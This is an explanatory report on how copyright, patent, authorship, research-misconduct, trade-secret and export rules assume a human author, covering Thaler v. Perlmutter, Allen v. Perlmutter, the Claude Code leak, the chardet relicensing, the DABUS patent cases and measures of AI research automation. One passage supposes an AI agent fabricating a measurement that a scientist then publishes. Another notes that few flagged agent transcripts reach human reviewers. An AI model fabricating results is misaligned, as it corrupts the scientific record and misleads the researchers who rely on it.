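# Laws and scientific rules that assume a human author, and what automated research does to them

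## What the rules assume about people, and how far research is now automated

Copyright, patent and trade-secret law, the authorship standards of scientific journals, research-misconduct policy and export controls govern what happens to research once it is done. They determine who owns a result, who gets credit for it, who takes the blame if it is false and who may see it. Legislators, agencies and journal editors wrote all six sets of rules for research done by people, and each depends on some fact about a person. AI systems now do a large share of the research at a few companies, and in that work the fact a rule depends on is sometimes missing.

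Copyright gives the author of a text, picture, computer program or other original work the exclusive right to copy it, to encourage people to make such works. In the United States, the Copyright Office registers claims and rejects those that do not qualify, and owners enforce their rights by suing in federal court. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after the application, and in return the inventor publishes how it works. The US Patent and Trademark Office examines applications, but patent owners must also sue to enforce their rights.

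Authorship of a scientific paper is a matter of custom more than law. It gives researchers credit and gives readers a named person who is accountable for the paper and whom they can ask to explain, correct or withdraw it. Journals enforce it by refusing or retracting papers, and many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Research-misconduct policy has more force. US federal rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that someone commits intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they are meant to keep the scientific record reliable and protect public research money. Universities investigate their own researchers, agencies such as the Office of Research Integrity (for health research) review the findings, and the government can bar a guilty researcher from federal funding.

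Trade-secret law protects information, such as a chemical process, that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue people who steal or leak it, and the Justice Department can prosecute theft. The law does not protect information that is readily ascertainable, meaning easy for others to work out by lawful means. Export controls, which serve national security and foreign policy, restrict the sale of listed goods abroad and the transfer of controlled technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on civilian goods with military uses, and the State Department runs those on arms. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States also counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

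### Five human roles

US law grants copyright only where a human being made the work, at least in part, which lawyers call the human authorship requirement. In patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, which means forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. The author and the inventor can easily be different people, as when an engineer writes the manual for a valve that a colleague invented.

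Scientific authorship and misconduct policy depend on a person who is responsible for a result. Journals want a signatory who can answer questions, and misconduct investigators need someone whose state of mind they can judge. Trade-secret law depends on the person who knows a secret, because its practical tools, such as non-disclosure agreements, work by binding people. Export controls depend on who receives information and, for deemed exports, on the recipient's nationality.

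In the table, "main" marks the role on which a rule chiefly depends and "also" a role that matters to it less.

| | Maker of the work | Mind that has the idea | Person who answers for it | Person who knows it | Person who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | main | | | | |
| Patents | | main | | | |
| Scientific authorship | also | also | main | | |
| Research misconduct | also | also | main | | |
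| Trade secrets | | | | main | also |
| Export controls | | | | | main |

The "also" entries need explanation. Journals usually expect the person accountable for a paper to have contributed to it. Federal rules define plagiarism as taking "another person's" ideas or words without credit, so both the plagiarist and the source must be people. The defendant in a trade-secret case is often whoever received the secret, such as a competitor that hired an employee who brought the files.

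The phrase "human authorship" describes the copyright test exactly, fits journals well, and fits patents if "author" includes "inventor". Trade-secret law and export controls have no such test. A method for training an AI model can be a trade secret, and a design file can be controlled technology, whoever or whatever wrote it. In Bloomberg Government's *Fusion of AI and Human Talent Puts IP Protection at a Crossroad* (2026), three lawyers at the firm Freshfields write that businesses may turn to trade secrets and contracts where copyright is unavailable, though secrecy gives little protection once a work is public or a rival has lawfully reverse-engineered it.

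### Three ways a rule can fail

When an AI system does the work, a rule built around one of these roles can fail in three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

In the simplest case, no right or duty arises. The Freshfields lawyers give the example of a drug. Courts and patent offices in the US, UK, Europe, China and Japan all refuse to accept an AI system as an inventor. If an AI system generates a compound and no human can honestly claim to have invented it, the patent office may reject the application, and generic manufacturers can then copy the drug as soon as its regulatory exclusivity runs out. The law has worked as written, so the company would need a new legal right to stop the copying.

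In other cases a duty exists, but nobody meets the conditions for having broken it. Suppose an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor or web browser) makes up a measurement, and a scientist publishes it in good faith. The scientist did not fabricate the result intentionally or knowingly, and the AI agent is not a person whom an agency can bar from funding. The obvious fix is to treat unchecked reliance on an AI agent as reckless, but then somebody has to decide how much checking is enough.

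Finally, a rule can still apply to someone when nobody can check whether people follow it, sometimes because the evidence does not exist. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that authorship, inventorship and liability all rest on tracing a work or a harm back to a human being, and that current AI agents interfere with that tracing. Their main example is an agent that searches the web and writes a research report. The user sets the question, the agent picks and weighs the sources, the user reacts, and the agent adjusts. After enough rounds, an insight in the report could have come from the agent or from the user's earlier hints. They argue that a provenance record, a log of which steps a person did and which an AI system did, would not settle the matter, because even a perfect log of messages does not show where an idea came from. Where reasonable records leave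 the origin unclear, they want the law to stop trying to trace it, treat human and AI contributions as equivalent, and give ownership to the person who orchestrated the work.

Sometimes the evidence exists, but there is too much of it for people to check. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Once AI agents were writing code, human review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of updates needed revision. The study covers software firms, not legal rules, but journal referees and patent examiners are in much the same position as those reviewers. At the AI company Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*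 (2026).

### How far research is automated at the end of 2026

Automated research means research in which AI systems, not people, do most of the choosing, running and writing up. Much AI use falls short of that, including most of the use behind the best-known statistics, which concern code. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also reported in the filing that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. That doesn't mean 45 times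 as much research, but it does show how much material there now is for people to check.

A more relevant measure came from Anthropic in September 2026. The company rated its own research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) through assistance and collaboration to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI system does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. Automated research, as defined above, starts at AL4. In August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the measured work, which is the AL4 standard, up from below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was at AL5.

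One weakness of these numbers is that an AI system graded its own model family's contribution. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, sorted them into categories, and had Claude study how staff and AI agents carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the levels. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, since the jump from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is hard to explain by grading alone. People still set the direction. In ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), the company explains "collaboration" as Claude doing "large chunks of work under close human direction". Anthropic also acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that no AI system yet designs and develops its own successor autonomously. METR, an independent evaluator, has separately estimated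 how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

### TasteVal: can an AI system choose experiments?

Research involves writing code, and also involves deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set out to measure the second skill separately. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and their test covers the last two.

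They wrote eight tasks of the kind AI researchers work on, such as curating training data or fine-tuning a model, and have kept them unpublished so that solutions cannot leak into the training of future models. Each task has a numerical score. The model under test plays the Researcher, which describes an experiment in words, reads the report that comes back, and describes the next one. A second AI agent, the Coder, writes the code and runs it. The Coder is the same model (Claude Opus 4.8) in every run, so the model under test gains no advantage from being a good programmer. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and 120 hours of elapsed time.

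For comparison, 24 human experts took the Researcher's role, with the same budgets and the same Coder. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field first and did not let them use AI to help design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline, which is a demanding standard.

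The main result is a ratio that the study calls the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing the model needed to reach the same score

The score used is the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and took a geometric mean over the runs, then over the tasks.

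Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half the computing that the best experts did. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differ so much between tasks. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven gives a similar 2.25. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert including salary. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final result has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching a good answer.

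TasteVal does not measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. The closest evidence on that is less favorable to AI systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random choice. The test measures agreement with human opinion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

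TasteVal tasks are also tidier than real research because they have quick, reliable scoring, fit on one chip and require no coordination. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, dropped from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts never attempted the harder version, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare with them.

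Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality, from "Tuned" (a known recipe with adjusted settings) up to "Invented" (containing at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature). None counted as Invented, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, of which 20% were Tuned, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. This doesn't show that AI systems cannot have new ideas, because tasks like these may just reward combining known components well. OpenAI's releases of mathematical results in 2026 are stronger evidence on whether AI systems can produce something new.

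The experiment also separates the roles on which the six rules depend. When a human expert was the Researcher, a person chose the experiment and an AI system wrote the code, so that person would have been a candidate for inventor under patent law, but an author for the program would have been hard to identify under copyright law. When Opus 5.5 was the Researcher, people wrote the task and AI systems did the rest. The transcripts record which agent proposed what, so the difficulty of tracing ideas that Mukherjee and Chang describe hardly arises. That difficulty is greatest in the middle of the scale, where people and AI agents keep revising each other's work, and where, by Anthropic's figures, roughly two-thirds of its research and development took place in August 2026. As work moves from there up to AL4, it should get easier to trace where an idea came from, and more often the source will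 not be a person.

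## Copyright: a picture with no human author, and software written by AI

The leading case on the human authorship requirement concerns a picture whose owner insisted that a machine had made it alone. Software, which is most of what AI research produces, is a harder subject because people and AI agents usually both contribute to it.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture that he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In May 2019 he applied to register the copyright, naming the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the claimant. He described the work as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture. Thaler asked for reconsideration twice. Each time he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship", but argued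 that this requirement had no basis in the Constitution or the statute. He also argued that he should own the machine's work on the same basis that a company can count as the author of what its employees produce. After the final refusal he sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office.

A district court sided with the Office in 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed on March 18, 2025. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Patricia Millett wrote for a three-judge panel that a human being must author every work "in the first instance". The Copyright Act never defines "author", so the judges looked at its other provisions on authors. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, and so must be able to own property. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights then pass to a widow, widower or child. The owner must sign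 to transfer a copyright. The Act protects unpublished works regardless of the author's nationality or domicile, and a joint work exists only if its authors intended to merge their contributions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

The judges' argument rests on the Act as a whole, which makes little sense if "author" can mean a machine. They did not make any one of these clauses a test of authorship. Plenty of authors have no children, and married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights.

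The history supported the same conclusion. The Office adopted the human authorship requirement in 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act. In 1978, a commission Congress had set up to study computers reported that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, was an "inert instrument" that did only what a person directed it to do. That is a poor description of an AI agent that works for hours and chooses its own steps, but this does little to weaken the ruling, because the judges were asking what Congress meant by "author" in 1976 and left any updating to Congress.

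Thaler's comparison with companies also failed. Under the Act, an employer is "considered the author" of what its employees write. The judges read "considered" to mean that the employer takes over a copyright that already exists because a human employee created the work. If no human wrote the work, there is no copyright to take over. By the same reasoning, an AI company cannot claim copyright in its agents' output by treating the agents as employees.

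In court, Thaler argued for the first time that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. The judges held that he had waived this argument by not making it to the Copyright Office. They also declined to decide whether the Constitution itself requires human authors (if it does, Congress could not remove the requirement by amending the Act) or how much an AI system may contribute to a human author's work. Judge Millett wrote that the rule requires only that the author be a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Someone in Thaler's position who had named himself as the author on the form would have had a better case. This is much of the reason the ruling will have little practical effect, as Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts.

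The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026. The refusal sets no precedent, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in other parts of the country. But a different result elsewhere is unlikely, because other appeals courts had already denied copyright to a garden of wildflowers and rejected a lawsuit in the name of a monkey that had photographed itself. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) treats it as apparently settled that a machine cannot be an author, and discusses what a person can claim in a work made with AI.

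### How much human work is enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) starts from the old distinction between an idea and its expression. Copyright covers the expression, such as the particular words of a poem, and never the idea. A person is therefore the author of AI output only to the extent that he or she determined the expression in it.

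The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user that much control, at least with the technology generally available at the time. The Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) quotes its reasoning that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas". Revising the prompt and trying again doesn't change this, because in the Office's view the user is only "re-rolling" the dice to get more results to choose from.

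Other kinds of contribution do count. Someone who edits AI output heavily enough owns the copyright in the changes. Someone who creatively selects and arranges AI-made pieces can own the copyright in the arrangement, but not in the pieces. In 2023 the Office applied this rule to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Its author kept the copyright in the text and in the arrangement of words and pictures, but lost it in the pictures. People who give an AI system their own drawing also keep the copyright in whatever parts of it remain visible in the output. Using AI to assist human creativity, rather than replace it, doesn't affect copyright. The Office would decide these questions case by case and saw no need for new legislation.

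Applicants have to tell the Copyright Office if a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-made material and exclude that material from the claim. A few words on the form are enough. A registration certificate creates a presumption in court that the copyright is valid, but a court can disregard the registration if the owner knowingly gave the Office false information. In 2023, a federal court in New Mexico did something similar to an owner who had knowingly claimed another person's material.

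### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen wants a court to overturn the U.S. Copyright Office's view of prompts. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with Midjourney, won a state art competition in 2022. The Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how he made it. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He picked one, asked for four variations on it, and accepted one of those. Then he retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

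Allen applied for registration in September 2022 as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office found out because the picture had been in the national news. It offered to register his own changes if he excluded the image Midjourney had generated. He declined, and he would not reveal his prompts either, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick. The Office refused registration, and Allen sued in federal court in Colorado.

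Allen argues that photographers also depend on a machine and on luck. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, chosen the costume and accessories, and arranged the light. Allen says his hundreds of rounds of choosing and refining are equivalent to those decisions.

The Office replies that effort is irrelevant and that the photographer, unlike Allen, decided what the picture looked like. Its best evidence is that Midjourney produced twelve quite different pitchers from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", and that a request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears and one with an ear missing. If the same words can lead to such different pictures, the person who wrote them did not determine the expression. Likewise, an art collector does not become the painter by commissioning a painting,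 giving directions and sending back several attempts.

This argument seems right about the Midjourney of 2022 but weaker for later tools. The government's lawyers concede in a footnote that the case does not concern models from early 2025 onward, which let a user edit an image step by step in plain English. They write that Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. A ruling against him may therefore decide little about people who work back and forth with an AI system on a single draft.

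Allen asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025, according to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*, and the Office made the same request in January 2026. The case was still pending on May 28, 2026, when Faegre Drinker wrote about it. The Office does register works that include AI-made material. It had registered "hundreds" of them by January 2025, and a year later its lawyers put the number of works made with AI in the thousands.

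### China and Britain

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court upheld copyright in an AI-generated picture, on facts much like Allen's. A man surnamed Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman. A blogger surnamed Liu posted it with a poem, without his permission and without his watermark. The court held that Li had put his own aesthetic judgment into the picture by choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and adjusting them until he liked the result. It ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan, about $70. The Beijing judges agreed with the American ones that an AI model cannot be an author, but disagreed on whether prompting is creative work. Their ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

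British law has a rule for works with no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation, and the copyright lasts 50 years. Under this rule, Thaler might well have owned the copyright in his picture. It is less clear who made the arrangements for agent-written code. It could be the engineer who wrote the prompt, the employer who paid for the computing or the company that trained the model. A more basic problem is that British courts ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a work without a human author could pass that test.

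Few cases have tested the section. Lawyers usually cite one about a video game of pool, in which the High Court held in 2006 that the programmer, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. The government consulted on repeal between December 2024 and February 2025, and said it would favor removing the protection unless it saw evidence that it did some good. Repeal would take an act of Parliament.

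### Software: a worked example

American law treats a computer program as a literary work but protects it less than a novel. Copyright covers the code but not the method it carries out. When courts compare two programs, they first exclude the parts that efficiency or compatibility required. Much of the code for training an AI model therefore has weak protection, even if a person wrote every line. The most valuable part is often a discovery, such as which mix of training data works well, and copyright has never covered discoveries.

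Courts also decided long before AI that telling a programmer what to write does not make someone an author. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman had told programmers which jobs a program should do and how it should order its data. A federal appeals court held that she was not an author because she had only described the program her company wanted. The U.S. Copyright Office relies on this case against Allen. In a 1991 case, by contrast, a man had given a printing firm a set of maps and directed in detail how to combine them. An appeals court held that he could be the author of the result because the printer had changed nothing of substance.

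An engineer who asks an agent for a program that loads training data is close to the woman in the 1989 case. An engineer who dictated every line would be close to the mapmaker, but engineers use agents to avoid that work. The hard cases lie in between, as when an engineer reads the agent's draft, rejects one function, keeps another and specifies how to restructure a third. That engineer has much more control than Allen had, and a court could reasonably find some authorship in the work.

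Suppose an AI company has a 100,000-line training codebase and an agent wrote 90,000 of the lines. (Claude writes at least 90% of new code at Anthropic.) Engineers substantially rewrote 5,000 of the agent's lines, accepted the other 85,000 unchanged, and decided how the parts of the program fit together. The table is based on the assumption that the Copyright Office's view of prompts is correct.

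| Part of the codebase | What the company can register | What copyright lets a rival copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines by engineers | All the original expression, with the company as author | Ideas and methods only |
| 5,000 agent lines that engineers rewrote | The engineers' changes | The agent's original lines |
| 85,000 agent lines, unchanged | Nothing | All of it |
| The overall selection and arrangement | The engineers' creative choices | Single agent-written parts, but not the arrangement |

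The company automatically owns the copyright in its engineers' code, because they wrote it as employees. It has to register before it can sue in the US, and on the form it would claim the human-written code, the edits and the arrangement, and exclude the rest. The Copyright Office is unlikely to check. For a long program it normally asks for only the first and last 25 pages of source code, perhaps 2,500 of the 100,000 lines, and it lets applicants black out trade secrets. The form's accuracy would matter only in a lawsuit, when the rival's lawyers could demand the company's records of who wrote what. Those records can be hard to interpret, which matters even more for patents.

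A rival with a copy of this code can take the 85,000 lines only if it can tell which they are. If it copies the whole program, it infringes the copyright in at least 10,000 lines. Its safest course is to have its own agent rewrite everything from a description of what the program does. That would be lawful even if people had written the original, provided the new version copied none of the old expression.

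Contracts cover some of what copyright does not. Engineers normally promise their employer confidentiality, and that promise applies to agent-written code as well as their own. An engineer who takes the 85,000 lines to a rival breaks the contract even though nobody owns a copyright in them. The rival signed nothing, so the company would need trade-secret law to take action against it. A clause assigning the engineer's copyrights to the company doesn't help, because the engineer has no copyright in those lines. The AI supplier's terms of service typically give the customer whatever rights the supplier has in the output, but the supplier has no copyright in the lines either.

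Open-source licenses also lose some of their force. A license is a copyright owner's permission to use code on certain conditions, and nobody needs permission to use code that has no owner. If the company published its codebase under a "copyleft" license, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms, a user could copy an agent-written part and ignore that requirement. The company would still be fully bound by other people's licenses, however. If the agent had reproduced a passage of someone else's copyleft code among the 85,000 lines, that programmer could enforce the license against the company.

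### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic ran into these questions on March 31, 2026, when it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. A new release on npm, a registry of software packages, included a source map, a file that lets anyone recover a compressed program's readable code. The leak contained 512,000 lines in 1,906 files, including 44 switches for features that were finished but not yet released, according to *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that human error in packaging caused the leak and that no customer data had leaked.

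Copies spread within hours. Anthropic responded with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which gives websites strong reasons to remove material when a copyright owner complains. Heise's *Claude Code Leak* reports 8,100 notices. Many were mistakes that affected Anthropic's own open-source community, and according to gentic.news, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, withdrew most of them. The remaining notices covered one repository (an online folder of code) and 96 copies of it.

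The notices presupposed that Anthropic owned a copyright in the code. Cherny had written on X that "pretty much 100%" of his team's code came from Claude Code and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, and that he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, had also said that Claude wrote the company's products entirely. *Will Anthropic stop boasting its “100% vibe coded” computer programs* (2026), a law blogger's post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, argues that such statements are a very bad idea for any company that wants copyright in its programs, at least until the courts have ruled on prompts. The blogger thinks the Copyright Office is wrong about prompts, but expects that companies will have to live with its position for now.

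Anthropic probably did have a valid claim against people who reposted the whole program. Cherny was describing recent months, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the older code people wrote. Heise reports that Claude wrote about 90% of the code. If that is right, people wrote about 51,000 lines, and anyone who posts the whole program copies those too. In a lawsuit, though, Anthropic would have to identify those lines, and the defendants would cite its executives' statements against it.

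The Python version raised a harder question. Within a day a developer had used an AI tool to rewrite Claude Code in another programming language, and the result, "claw-code", collected 100,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes) in a day, according to O'Reilly. An analysis on Mondaq explains that copyright owners also control translations, so a rewrite in another programming language can infringe if it carries over protectable expression from the original. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, was therefore too quick to declare claw-code proof against takedown on the grounds that a rewrite is a new creative work. The doubt about human authorship matters more here than for the plain copies. A rewrite takes over a program's structure but few of its lines, so Anthropic would have to show that its engineers, not Claude, devised that structure.

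Nobody has to prove authorship to send a takedown notice. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for damages, but an honest belief in a doubtful copyright is a good defense. Companies can therefore keep using notices to remove copies of their AI-written code for some time before a judge has to decide whether they own the copyright.

### The chardet rewrite

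Chardet is a Python library that guesses which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote it and released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft license, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it for more than a decade. Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the MIT license, which lets people do almost anything with the code as long as they keep the copyright notice (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). Pilgrim objected. Blanchard had wanted the change since at least 2014, because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the modules that come with the language. He had Claude Code write a new implementation and published the design documents. He also ran a plagiarism detector, which found an average similarity of 0.04% with the old code, according to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*.

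The LGPL binds the new version only if it contains protected expression from the old one. Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that it does. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any copyrightable material that survived from earlier versions.

The argument against Blanchard is that his rewrite was not a proper "clean room", in which one team studies the old program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the old code writes the new one. Blanchard knew the old code better than anyone, and Claude had very probably seen it in training, since it had been public for years. But a clean room is only a way to prove that nobody copied, and without one a court would compare the two programs. The measured similarity of 0.04% is very low, even if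 a detector of this kind can miss similarities in design, so Pilgrim's legal case looks weak. ShiftMag objects to Blanchard's conduct, arguing that he should have released the rewrite as a separate project instead of keeping the old name, repository and package listing. That objection is reasonable, but it isn't a matter of copyright law.

The new license may have a weaker legal basis than the old one. If Claude wrote version 7.0.0 from Blanchard's instructions, the Copyright Office's reasoning implies that nobody owns most of it, which leaves the MIT license little to apply to. Hardly anyone will notice, because the MIT license requires so little. It would matter a great deal for a copyleft project that accepted large amounts of agent-written code, because users could use those parts in closed products.

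Willison also points out that a clean-room rewrite used to take several teams weeks or months, and coding agents can now do a version of it in hours. Software copyright was valuable partly because writing an equivalent program was slow and expensive. Its value is shrinking for human-written code too, whatever courts decide about authorship.

### Whether anything is lost

The D.C. Circuit reasoned that denying machines copyright should not reduce the number of works, because copyright exists to encourage people to create and machines "do not respond to economic incentives". People who create with the help of AI can still claim copyright in what they contribute.

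Thaler had already argued that the incentive matters to the people who build and run the machines. That argument is stronger for companies than it was for him. In a passage the D.C. Circuit quotes, the Supreme Court said that copyright encourages works "that others might reproduce more cheaply". A company that pays engineers, rents chips and runs hundreds of experiments to get one good training program is in that position, because a rival pays only to copy it. Some commenters on the U.S. Copyright Office's study similarly argued that protecting AI-made material would bring more works and benefit the public. Others feared that a flood of such material would weaken people's incentive to create. The Office recommended no change.

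The evidence so far favors the Office, at least for software. Anthropic's output of code per engineer rose sharply after 2024, while the Office was saying that prompts do not create a copyright. Writing code also needs little encouragement when it costs as little as the AI systems' runs in TasteVal did. But these facts show only that companies do not depend on copyright, because the largest AI companies keep their training code on their own servers and rely on secrecy. A company that ships its software to customers cannot hide it as well, as the Claude Code leak showed.

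Open-source programmers who use copyleft have the most to lose. They use copyright to make other people share their improvements, and most are not trying to earn money from copying. They cannot fall back on secrecy, because their purpose is to publish the code. As an agent writes more of a project, they can enforce the license on less of it.

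## Patents: the DABUS applications and the 2025 US guidance on AI-assisted inventions

Thaler fought over patents in parallel with his copyright campaign (Holland & Knight, 2026), and he lost most of the patent cases too. Those cases established that a machine cannot be an inventor in the US or Britain, but not who, if anyone, is the inventor when a person and an AI system work on something together. That question is harder to decide for patents than for copyright, because conception happens in a person's head and a patent office hears about it only from the applicant.

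### What Thaler said the machine invented

DABUS stands for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. According to Mukherjee and Chang, one of its neural networks generates variations on its training data and another rates them for novelty and usefulness. Thaler credited DABUS with inventing a food and drink container with a fractal wall, whose ridges carry smaller ridges of a similar shape, and a light that flashes in a way meant to attract attention in an emergency. He applied for British patents in late 2018 and American ones in July 2019.

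Thaler gave a factual reason for not naming himself as the inventor. In a statement that the judge quoted in the High Court of England and Wales' *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), he accepted that a person can sometimes be the inventor of what a machine produces, for example by writing a program to solve a particular problem, choosing its data skilfully, or spotting what was inventive in the output. Thaler said he had done none of this. According to him, DABUS had only general knowledge of the field, nobody had built it to solve a particular problem, and it had itself identified the two ideas as new and important. He argued that a person given the same training would count as the inventor.

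Thaler and his collaborators also wanted a ruling that AI systems can make inventions and that the systems' owners can patent those inventions. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin described the applications as test cases. An application naming Thaler as the inventor would have tested neither claim.

No office or court ever checked Thaler's claim that DABUS invented unaided. The British and American judges decided the cases assuming it was true, so their rulings are not evidence that a 2018 machine invented anything on its own.

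### How the offices and courts ruled

Thaler wrote in the field for the inventor's last name on the US forms that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He submitted the inventor's sworn statement on DABUS's behalf, along with a document transferring the machine's rights to himself. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rejected the applications, and a district court agreed. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the decision in August 2022.

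The Federal Circuit had an easier task in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) than the D.C. Circuit had with copyright, because the Patent Act defines "inventor". Judge Stark pointed out that the definition refers to the "individual" who invented or discovered something, and that the Supreme Court had already read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being. The Act also refers to inventors as "himself or herself", never "itself". Thaler cited a provision that patentability does not depend on how an invention was made, but the judges answered that it concerns whether an invention is obvious, not who may be an inventor. They expressly left open whether people can patent what they invent with AI's help. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023, as Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision* reports.

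Every British judge who considered the matter agreed that DABUS could not be an inventor, because the Patents Act 1977 requires a person. They disagreed on whether Thaler could still be granted the patents. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss would have let the applications proceed, because Thaler had honestly stated who he thought the inventor was and it was not the office's role to reject an honest answer. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view in December 2023. It held that an employer or buyer can own an invention only by acquiring the rights of a human inventor, and that owning a machine does not confer those rights. Lord Kitchin added that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a very sophisticated tool.

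Two days later Thaler filed a form naming himself as the inventor in a related application. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". The office refused it, and in September 2025 the High Court dismissed his appeal because the form was "obviously defective" on its face.

Decisions elsewhere varied. The European Patent Office refused the applications in January 2020, and its board of appeal confirmed this in December 2021. Germany's Federal Supreme Court reached a compromise in June 2024. It accepted a form that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention, but rejected one adding that DABUS had created it. In June 2025 a Swiss court held that Thaler was an inventor because he had supplied the data and training and had recognized the result as an invention.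 Thaler himself and the High Court in London had thought much the same role insufficient.

South Africa is the only country where DABUS appears as the inventor on a patent. The grant carries little weight, because the South African office checks only whether an application meets formal requirements. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks this is the likely reason the patent was granted. The grant also does not help Thaler in the United States. An American application can normally claim the earlier filing date of a foreign one for the same invention, but the USPTO refuses this if the foreign application names an AI system as the sole inventor.

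### Conception

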